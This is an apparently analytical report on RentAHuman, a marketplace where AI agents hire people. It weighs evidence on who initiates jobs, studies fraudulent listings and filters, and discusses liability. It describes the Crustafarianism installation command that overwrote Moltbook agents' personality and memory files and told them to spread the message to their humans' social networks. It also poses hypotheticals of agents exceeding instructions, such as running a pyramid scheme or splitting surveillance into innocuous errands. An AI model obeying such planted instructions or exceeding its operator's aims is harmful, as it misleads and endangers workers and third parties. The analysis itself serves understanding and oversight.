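Research on Moltbook suggests that a burst of activity may even be a sign of human involvement. Moltbook is a Reddit-style forum for AI agents that opened four days before RentAHuman. Many of its agents run on OpenClaw, which wakes them every few hours to read the forum and decide whether to post. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used this schedule to look for agents acting on their timers. Li took the gaps between each agent's posts and divided their standard deviation by their mean. The result is close to 0 for an agent that posts roughly every four hours and around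 2 for one that posts several times in ten minutes and then stays silent for two days.

Li treats a score below 0.5 as autonomous and a score above 1 as a sign that people were prompting the agent. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5 and 54.8% scored above 1. The "Claude" account on RentAHuman posted in bursts, with at least 16 of the 19 gaps between bounties under two minutes. Mehta and Deshkumar consider these bursts consistent with autonomous operation. Li's method, however, would class the account as human-influenced if the other gaps lasted for hours.

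Neither conclusion is reliable. An agent that needs a courier will post when there is a parcel to deliver, so its timing may be irregular without any human prompting. Li's main check on the method relies on an outage of about 44 hours at Moltbook, but Li reports in one place that human-operated agents returned first and in another that timer-driven agents did.

Li has better evidence that people used scripts. Four Moltbook accounts made nearly a third of all comments, almost entirely on one day. When they commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li attributes the accounts to one person, although the comments were varied enough that several people may have controlled them.

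Near-identical bounty titles are at least as consistent with a script as with an agent. Mehta and Deshkumar found 55 groups of near-duplicate titles among the February bounties, including software tasks from one MCP account and phone checks from a single API key. They argue that people writing each title independently would not produce such uniform text. That is probably true, but a person who saved a template and changed a few words each time would produce similar titles.

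The links in the bounties are evidence of how requesters collected the results. Thirty-three bounties contained outside links, and 13 of those came through the API or MCP. GroundAssist's bounties included temporary addresses from the network company Cloudflare, which can connect the public internet to a program on a private computer. The "this computer" (localhost) addresses are weaker evidence of automation than Mehta and Deshkumar suggest, because developers routinely use them when testing software, and GroundAssist's developer may have forgotten to replace them.

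The links are good evidence that a program was waiting for the workers' answers. They don't show whether a person or a language model chose the library, so GroundAssist's jobs could be at level 2 or level 3.

### The best-known cases

The table gives the most likely initiation level for five jobs or groups of jobs often cited as examples of agents hiring people.

| Job | Level | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
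| A cold drink in Barcelona, posted by "Clawdia" | 2 or 3 | The job came through MCP, but someone probably supplied the recipient's plans |
| Beer for the ClawCon convention | 3, if the published account is complete | The agent reportedly noticed the shortage |
| Preachers for "Memeothy" | 2 or 3 | Spreading the religion was already a goal, but the source of the idea to pay preachers is unknown |
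| Software jobs posted by "Cursor Agent" | Probably 2 | A developer had to connect the coding assistant to RentAHuman |
| A sign in Budapest | 1 | A human artist commissioned it |

Mehta and Deshkumar write that the agent Clawdia specified the place, time, recipient and drink "with no apparent human review". They treat the job as suggestive evidence that an agent did something its operator had not anticipated, though they can't rule out that a person was behind the account. The lack of visible review is weak evidence, because an operator's private instructions would not appear in a public listing.

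The listing asked the worker to meet "him today at exactly 19:30". An agent wouldn't know where a man would be that evening unless someone told it or it could read his messages or calendar. The operator may have dictated the whole errand as a demonstration, and may have been the man at the door. If the operator had asked only for a nice surprise for a friend, and the agent had thought of paying someone to bring a drink, the job would be at level 3.

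The beer order at ClawCon is still the best candidate for level 3, but that depends largely on how the agent in Semafor's account knew that supplies were low. If a volunteer typed "we're nearly out of beer", the agent chose what to do about it, but only after a strong hint. The organizers had let an agent help run their convention, so they also had a reason to make the story sound as impressive as possible.

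**Memeothy's preachers.** Memeothy describes itself as a prophet of Crustafarianism, a religion about crustaceans and molting that appeared on Moltbook in January. It used RentAHuman to hire people to preach. According to *AI Agents Are Now Hiring Humans*, this was the first completed transaction on the site. But Teletica reported on 11 February that only one person, the start-up chief executive Pierre Vannier, had publicly claimed to have been paid for a job there. He received crypto for reviewing files. Both reports could be accurate if the preachers had not spoken publicly about their pay.

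An agent that invented a religion and recruited preachers for it would come close to level 4, but the evidence about Crustafarianism's origins makes it doubtful that an agent did this. Li traced the religion to a post from 29 January that announced 63 remaining seats for prophets. The account posted at irregular intervals, and Li considers the absurd humor a sign of a human author. Both are weak evidence, and a language model can also write absurd humor.

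*Mind Viruses* (2026), a study of ideas that spread between agents, reports that one agent made most of the posts about the religion. Running the religion's installation command replaced an agent's personality and memory files with versions containing the gospel. A recruiting post also contained instructions for agents to spread the message on other platforms, including "your human's social networks".

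If Memeothy was working from instructions like these, they already gave it the goal of winning converts. Paying human preachers would be level 3 if Memeothy came up with the idea as a way to reach that goal, and level 2 if the operator suggested it. The operator may also have written the instructions. *Mind Viruses* notes that some of the religion's spread may have come from people who found its website interesting.

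An MCP account named **Cursor Agent** posted seven software and design jobs, apparently from inside Cursor, a code editor with an AI assistant. Mehta and Deshkumar suggest that such an assistant could outsource parts of its work without the developer noticing. This is possible, but someone would first have had to connect the editor to RentAHuman, so the developer probably knew that hiring was an option.

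The guide on Pkg Stats shows an easier way to produce such listings. Its testing instructions include typing a request to rent a human into Cursor's chat window. Someone testing the connection, or a developer who just wanted a designer, could have done something similar. The jobs would be at level 3 only if the developer had asked for finished software and the assistant had decided that a person should do part of the work.

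Peter Weiler, the artist behind the $70 sign job in Budapest, is also a doctoral student, and he told Pérez Colomé that he found RentAHuman during his research. The sign, in Hungarian and English, advertised an AI employer, although the worker's employer was human. If an agent posted the job for Weiler, the level would be 2, but the idea would still have been his.

### Three views of who is hiring

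RentAHuman claimed on its home page in December that "AI agents can now hire people in the real world", and its profile on Y Combinator's site presents "AI creating and coordinating work in the physical economy" as the exciting opportunity. The claim can be true even if agents don't post most of the jobs. RentAHuman's tools let an operator give an agent a goal and leave most of the hiring to it, and the beer order is the kind of hire one would expect from this setup.

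The public evidence may also miss the most ordinary cases. A company whose agent pays someone $20 to check a shop window has little reason to tell a reporter, and if the agent posts the job through a browser, the listing will look as if a person posted it.

An agent following a person's instructions can still make some decisions itself. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that operators define Moltbook agents' beliefs and posting rules in configuration files, but argues that the agents' behavior is more than simple human activity. If an operator tells an agent to keep an office running and the agent hires a plumber, the decision to hire is the agent's. However, the beer order is the only one of the five cases above with a specific reason to think the agent had the idea, and the evidence is a news report.

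A more skeptical view is that the listings are mostly publicity by people and start-ups. The early offers listed by The Decoder included a request to hold a sign about AI and a $5 photo request from an AI collective with its own website. Either could have been meant to attract attention. Teletica notes that Liteplo shared the sign-holding offers on X. He also worked for one of the companies he cited as users, and Vannier ran a start-up. "OmegaAI Bot" used its bounties to sell automation software for the marketplace and recruit salespeople for it.

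The flower delivery that an agent offered Reece Rogers was also a stunt for an AI start-up. RentAHuman benefits from press coverage of such stunts, and in December its home page listed "5 featured publications" next to the number of profiles.

Publicity explains the famous jobs better than the ordinary ones. Someone who needs a registered parcel collected from the post office probably wants the parcel rather than attention. Marketing campaigns were among the most common categories in May, but many may have been regular advertising unrelated to making AI look impressive.

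If an operator asks an agent to attract attention and the agent decides to pay someone to hold a sign, the job is both a publicity stunt and a level 3 hire. So even if every famous listing was a stunt, agents could have thought of some of them.

Liteplo told Pérez Colomé in October 2026, "Most listings are posted by humans who run or use agents." This is fairly credible, because a founder who sells the idea of AI employers has little to gain from admitting that people do most of the posting. It also agrees with the two studies, which found that 67.3% of the February bounties came through the website and 86.8% of the May listings had a human label.

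However, his statement covers different situations. Someone who "uses" an agent might write the job personally and have the agent submit it, or might not involve the agent in that job. Someone who "runs" an agent might give it a budget and find out about the hire afterwards. These jobs could be at level 1, 2 or 3. The studies provide less support for the second half of his statement, because a posting through the website does not show that the requester has an agent.

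Liteplo added that RentAHuman can tell agents and humans apart because users identify themselves, so he was relying at least partly on the same kind of label that YeckehZaare could not verify. RentAHuman could check users' answers against private records such as API connections and payment details, but Liteplo didn't mention doing so. His account is still the best supported of the three for most listings, although it doesn't show how many of the rest agents decided to post themselves.

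### Records that would settle the question

To classify a single job, an investigator would first read the agent's log up to the first mention of hiring, including whatever started the agent, such as a message from the operator, a timer or an automatic notification. In Clawdia's case, if the operator's message named the venue and the drink, that would settle the job at level 2. If the operator asked only for a surprise and the model itself then suggested hiring someone, that would support level 3.

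The log for that day may not be enough, because an agent also has standing instructions. *When Agents Talk* names three files that shape the behavior of Moltbook agents: SOUL.md, HEARTBEAT.md and MEMORY.md. An operator could have written "hire a preacher whenever you can afford one" in one of these files weeks earlier. The agent would then seem to act on its own when its timer triggered it. The investigator would need copies of the files from before the hire, since people and software can change them later.

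RentAHuman's records could confirm parts of the operator's version of events, since the company should be able to tell whether an agent registered itself or paired with an operator, when its commands arrived, and who paid. The spending controls that API Evangelist describes could also help. If the operator approved a general budget weeks before the job, the agent may have decided how to spend it, but an operator who added the job's exact price an hour beforehand probably knew about the job.

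The platform's webhooks are less useful for this purpose because most report events after the offer, such as applications and messages from workers. They could help show that an agent chose a worker while its operator was asleep, but not that the agent had the idea for the job. RentAHuman signs each webhook with a secret code that the operator also has, so the operator could forge a notification. An investigator would therefore need RentAHuman's own copy of the notification.

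Mehta and Deshkumar propose accurate labels for agents and a public note on each bounty recording whether it came through MCP, the API or the website. Anyone could then track the channels from month to month. The notes wouldn't show who decided on a job, though, so judging the whole market would take more information.

An independent auditor could get a better estimate by randomly sampling paid jobs from each channel and asking the requesters for their logs. If agents often hire on their own initiative, the idea should first appear in the model's output in many of those logs. If Liteplo is right, most jobs should begin with something a person wrote. To test the publicity explanation, the auditor would also have to find out who the requesters were and what they wanted from the job, and record this separately from the initiation level. If a requester refuses to share logs, the auditor should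 keep the job in the results as unknown, because people who staged a hire have the most reason to refuse.

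## Screening and stopping jobs, and who answers for them

Some of RentAHuman's early listings were for jobs that involved helping with fraud. Mehta and Deshkumar looked for such jobs among the 303 February bounties they studied, sorted them into six classes, and tested whether simple filters could have caught them.

### Six kinds of abusive job

Two coders read every bounty separately and marked whether it raised a security concern. They disagreed on 24, discussed those, and left out any they still couldn't agree on.

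| Class | Bounties | What the requester wanted | Median pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | Accounts on other services, often in bulk | $13 |
| Identity proxy | 4 | Someone to pose as another person at work | $60 an hour |
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | Facts or photographs about a place, an organization or a person | $10 |
| Social-media manipulation | 5 | Follows and comments | $1 |
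| Login-code requests | 1 | Help with one-time security codes | $60 |
| Referral fraud | 5 | Sign-ups to financial services through referral links | $4 |

People did apply for these jobs. One account-creation listing drew 87 applications and the login-code request drew 79, while the median bounty in the sample had 29.

Reconnaissance is the largest class, with 12 bounties, and the most loosely defined. Seven were GroundAssist's library phone calls, and another was the request for glacier photographs. A much more worrying one came from a requester who wanted a worker to find and approach a named person in San Francisco.

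The coders also marked the cold drink job in Barcelona as a security concern. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) quotes more of that listing, in which the agent asks for someone to meet "My human David". David was probably the agent's own operator, so the job looks harmless. It also seems more likely that he dictated the listing, which would put the job at level 2 on the initiation scale.

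The 35 classifications come to about 12% of the bounties. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research that found roughly 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com involved abuse, so RentAHuman's share was not unusually high for an online labor market.

### Seven simple filters

Mehta and Deshkumar then wrote seven filters. Six flag suspicious wording, such as requests to create accounts or to move the conversation off the platform. The seventh flags low-priced bounties with many worker spots. Together, the filters flagged 52 of the 303 bounties (17.2%). Mehta and Deshkumar count 51 of those as abuse and one as a false alarm.

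This result overstates how well the filters work, because their designers already knew which listings they had to catch. Mehta and Deshkumar finished nearly all the labeling first and argue that this order prevents circularity. It kept the filters from influencing most of the labels, but what the labels showed could still shape the filters. Every bounty that the coders had marked matched at least one filter, which is easy to achieve when you can keep adjusting the filters until nothing is missed. A fair test would run the unchanged filters on later listings, whose posters might also have learned to word them differently.

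Two other decisions kept false alarms down. Mehta and Deshkumar did not count obvious tests and spam as false alarms. They also reviewed two flagged bounties again, which one coder had considered borderline, and decided both were abusive. If those two had stayed in the harmless group, there would have been three false alarms, still a small number.

A more serious problem is that the paper's counts don't match. The six classes add up to 35 bounties, but only 33 different ones, because two bounties are each in two classes. Yet the filter results include 51 abuse cases, and the coders were supposed to put every case in a class. The low-price filter alone reportedly caught 34, but the classes in which any bounty had more than one spot add up to only 30.

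At least 18 of the 51 cases therefore have no class. They may be real abuse that the class table omits. But if only the 33 classified bounties were abusive, 19 of the 52 flags (more than a third) would be false alarms.

The filters could still help choose which listings a person should check. At February's rate they would have flagged about four a day, few enough for one moderator to read. Rejecting listings automatically would be riskier, because the real false-alarm rate is very uncertain.

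### Moderation rules

Mehta and Deshkumar saw no sign of moderation in February. Listings for bulk account creation stayed up for their full run, and several problematic bounties had the platform's "certified" badge. Ordinary bot detection would not have helped much, since the automated postings came through RentAHuman's own API and MCP channels with valid credentials. A moderator or filter has to check the task described in each listing.

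That evidence covers only the site's first three weeks and can't show whether RentAHuman has started screening jobs since. On 3 December, RentAHuman's home page invited requesters to "post anything" and left them to review the worker's proof. It listed no banned jobs, but sites usually put such rules on a separate page, so this is weak evidence that none were banned. In July, API Evangelist counted nine documented rate limits on the company's software. Such limits can slow down an account that posts in bulk, but they don't separate fraudulent jobs from legitimate ones such as parcel pickups.

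Some other marketplaces explicitly ban certain activities. Fiverr's *Community Standards* prohibit hacking, impersonation, phishing and doxxing (publishing someone's private details), on penalty of permanent suspension. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *acceptable use policy* prohibits illegal and fraudulent uses and makes users responsible for any automation tool they run. AI Agent Store's *Claw Earn Content & Acceptable Use Policy*, which covers a task marketplace still in beta, prohibits fraud, credential theft and stalking, among other things. Together, these rules would cover most of the fraud found in February if they were enforced.

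GetterDone, a service through which agents hire gig workers, relies on user approval. Implexa's *getterdone* listing describes a confirmation in the conversation before every paid action and spending caps that the server enforces. Mehta and Deshkumar propose human approval for bounties that exceed a risk threshold. Approval by the operator would catch an agent that had misunderstood its instructions, but it would not stop an operator who intended fraud. The platform's staff would have to approve those jobs.

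### Who can stop a job

Switching off an agent may not stop the jobs it has posted. The table draws on the commands in the May guide on Pkg Stats and on how escrow and wallets work. Entries marked with an asterisk are inferences.

| Who | Before anyone is hired | After a worker is assigned | Once money is in escrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Cancel the bounty or reject applicants | Use the same cancel command* | Open a dispute, which freezes the money |
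| Operator | Do the same through the agent's account,* or revoke its API key | The same* | The same* |
| Holder of the wallet key | Refuse to fund the job* | Withhold any direct payment not yet sent* | Nothing with the key alone* |
| Platform | Hide or delete the listing* | Step in and close the job* | Decide disputes |
| Worker | Withdraw the application | Stop working* | Stop working, or ask the platform for help* |

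The guide gives no rule on what a requester owes an assigned worker after cancelling, or on when the requester gets the escrow back. A rival, renthuman.ru, has a clearer refund rule. According to Glama, cancelling a task there returns the escrow only for unfilled places, so the money for workers already hired apparently stays in escrow.

Revoking an API key is immediate and permanent, but the guide does not say this cancels the account's bounties. An operator in a hurry might also delete the private key that controls the agent's identity and lose access to the bounties and conversations attached to it, which could leave a live offer that only RentAHuman could remove. It is safer to cancel the jobs first, then revoke the API key and shut down the agent. The operator should still check the listings afterward, because an agent with a working key can reactivate a bounty.

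### When the requester stops responding

The guide gives no date on which an open public bounty closes if it is abandoned, so applicants could wait indefinitely for an answer. Someone already assigned to such a bounty is worse off, because they may do the work and find that no money was set aside for it.

Workers hired through a personal bounty are better protected because they are paid automatically two days after the deadline. Enterprise accounts are an exception because they pay at the end, so if the customer disappears, there is no deposit to release.

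A proposed standard for job escrow on the Ethereum blockchain has the opposite default. The text published on Ethereum Improvement Proposals lets anyone trigger a refund to the client once a job has expired, even if the worker has already submitted the work. An evaluator can approve the payment before then. If there is no independent evaluator, the client has that role and could get both the work and the refund by not responding.

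### A parcel and a missing agent

The guide's examples include a $35 job to collect a package from a post office, and in February The Decoder quoted a real listing for a registered package at a USPS office. Suppose an agent creates a $35 personal bounty for such a job with a Friday deadline, and its operator pays the money into escrow. The courier collects the package on Thursday. The operator then switches the agent off before it sends the delivery address.

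| What happens next | Basis |
|---|---|
| The job stays assigned and the $35 stays in escrow | Inference: cancelling requires a separate command |
| The courier asks where to take the parcel, and nobody answers | Inference: the agent is off and the operator may not be checking its messages |
| RentAHuman stops notifying the agent's server after ten failed attempts in a row | Documented, if the agent had set up notifications |
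| If someone with access to the account opens a dispute in time, the money freezes and staff decide | Documented |
| If nobody does, the $35 goes to the courier on Sunday | Documented |
| The courier still has the parcel | Inference: the guide has no rule about goods in a worker's possession |

So the courier would be paid for a delivery that never happened, and the owner would be left without the parcel. Payment goes through automatically if the requester says nothing, which is sensible when a photographer has delivered the photographs but works badly for half-finished errands. If the operator opened a dispute, RentAHuman's staff would have to decide how much of the $35 the collection was worth, and the guide doesn't explain how they would do that.

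The courier should probably tell RentAHuman what happened, keep the messages, and offer to return the parcel to the post office. Keeping the parcel or throwing it away would be risky, since it belongs to someone who may have had no part in the mix-up.

If the job had been an ordinary public bounty, the courier might have received nothing. Under the terms Clubic described in September, the courier would have a claim against the operator but would first have to find out who the operator was.

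### When the worker doesn't know the purpose

A courier could also unknowingly carry stolen goods. Krook, a researcher at the University of Antwerp, asks who would be guilty if an agent planned a crime and hired people for the physical parts. He works mainly from English criminal law, which normally requires both an act and a guilty state of mind.

A worker's liability depends on what they knew. English law calls a person who is used to commit a crime without knowing it an "innocent agent", and "agent" here means a human being. Krook's example is an old case in which a man gave his wife a poisoned apple and she passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder. A courier who didn't know what was in the parcel would be protected as the wife was, but one who suspected the truth and deliberately avoided asking might not be.

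An operator who orders a crime is guilty even if an agent planned it and strangers carried it out. Criminal liability is much harder to assign when the operator asks for something legal. In Krook's main example, someone tells an agent to "make me lots of money", and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people to run it. The operator didn't intend a crime, the developer didn't foresee one, and the workers may not have understood the scheme. Prosecutors can't charge the agent either, because it is not a legal person, so there may be nobody to convict for the crime.

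Krook calls this a responsibility gap. To measure it, he assesses the liability of the operator, the agent, the developer and the worker in five scenarios: an agent that exceeds its instructions, an operator with criminal aims, an operator nobody can identify, a group of operators, and a network of agents. In one of the 20 resulting cases the party is clearly liable, in ten it could be liable depending on what it knew, intended or neglected, and in nine it is not liable.

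The nine results are a poor measure of the gap. Each describes one party in one scenario, and five of them concern the AI agent, which cannot be guilty in any scenario. The agent is counted among the parties who escape liability even when a criminal operator goes to prison. A real gap exists only if everyone in the same scenario escapes liability. That can happen when an agent exceeds a lawful instruction and the workers know nothing, or when a long chain of agents separates the operator from the crime. The unidentified operator is a different problem, because that person may well be guilty but the police can't find them.

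### How well the February jobs fit the argument

The gap was still hypothetical in the February data. Mehta and Deshkumar found direct evidence of people using the platform for abuse, which is the easiest of Krook's scenarios. The Barcelona drink and the software jobs posted by "Cursor Agent" were their possible examples of an agent exceeding its instructions, and none of these jobs was a crime. They saw no case of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads.

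Not all the workers would have counted as innocent agents, either. One identity-proxy listing asked for someone to present another person's professional profile as their own in job interviews, with "discretion" throughout. Anyone who took that job would have known about the deception. Someone who phoned a library for its opening hours did nothing wrong, whatever the requester planned to do with the answer. The account-creation jobs are less clear, since a worker might know that the accounts were false but not what they were for.

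JURIST describes a harder case, where someone tells an agent to learn a person's daily routine and the agent splits the surveillance into harmless-looking errands for several workers. By Krook's reasoning, the person who gave the instruction would be responsible if the surveillance was a crime. But proving it would be difficult, because each worker knows only their own part and the operator holds the agent's log.

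A filter that checks one listing at a time would miss this too. RentAHuman could compare all the jobs from one account, though an operator with several agent identities could spread the jobs across them. Krook's tables leave out the platform as a party, a significant omission because RentAHuman may be the only party besides the operator that can see all of an account's listings.

### What the platform's terms can settle

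JURIST's commentator points out that an agent has no legal identity, so the worker's contract has to be with someone else, who could be the agent's developer, the account's owner or the platform. The terms Clubic described reasonably make the client responsible for the agent's actions. They work less well for an agent that registered itself with only a name and an email address, since there may be no identifiable client to hold responsible.

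The terms also can't settle criminal guilt. A clause that makes the client responsible doesn't establish the intent a prosecutor has to prove, and it doesn't excuse a platform or worker who knew about a crime. Intent is less of an obstacle in civil claims, which, as JURIST notes, depend on what the defendant should have foreseen. An operator who couldn't be convicted might therefore still have to pay damages.

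Whether the worker is an employee is another open question. JURIST argues that exact instructions strengthen the case for employment, and compares RentAHuman with Uber. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that Uber's drivers were "workers" entitled to the minimum wage, largely because the company controlled them so closely. An Amsterdam appeals court reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers in January 2026. A single $35 errand seems a weaker case than regular driving, though someone who did a daily monitoring job for one requester for months would have a better one.

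Krook proposes closing the gap with strict liability, which requires no proof of intent, for operators and workers who take commonly known risks. This makes more sense for operators, who decide how much money and freedom an agent gets. Workers see only the task description, and strict liability could punish the people the innocent-agent rule protects. Krook also proposes new liability for developers but rejects punishing the agent, because its user could start another copy.

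JURIST's account of RentAHuman cites no lawsuit or regulatory action against the company as of July 2026. This is weak evidence that there had been none, since a dispute over $35 would rarely attract attention. Krook discusses a real case that involved a chatbot but no hiring. In 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail went to Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen, after a companion on the app Replika had encouraged him. The judge who sentenced him in 2023 found that this encouragement was part of the reason for his crime, but did not decide whether the chatbot was culpable.
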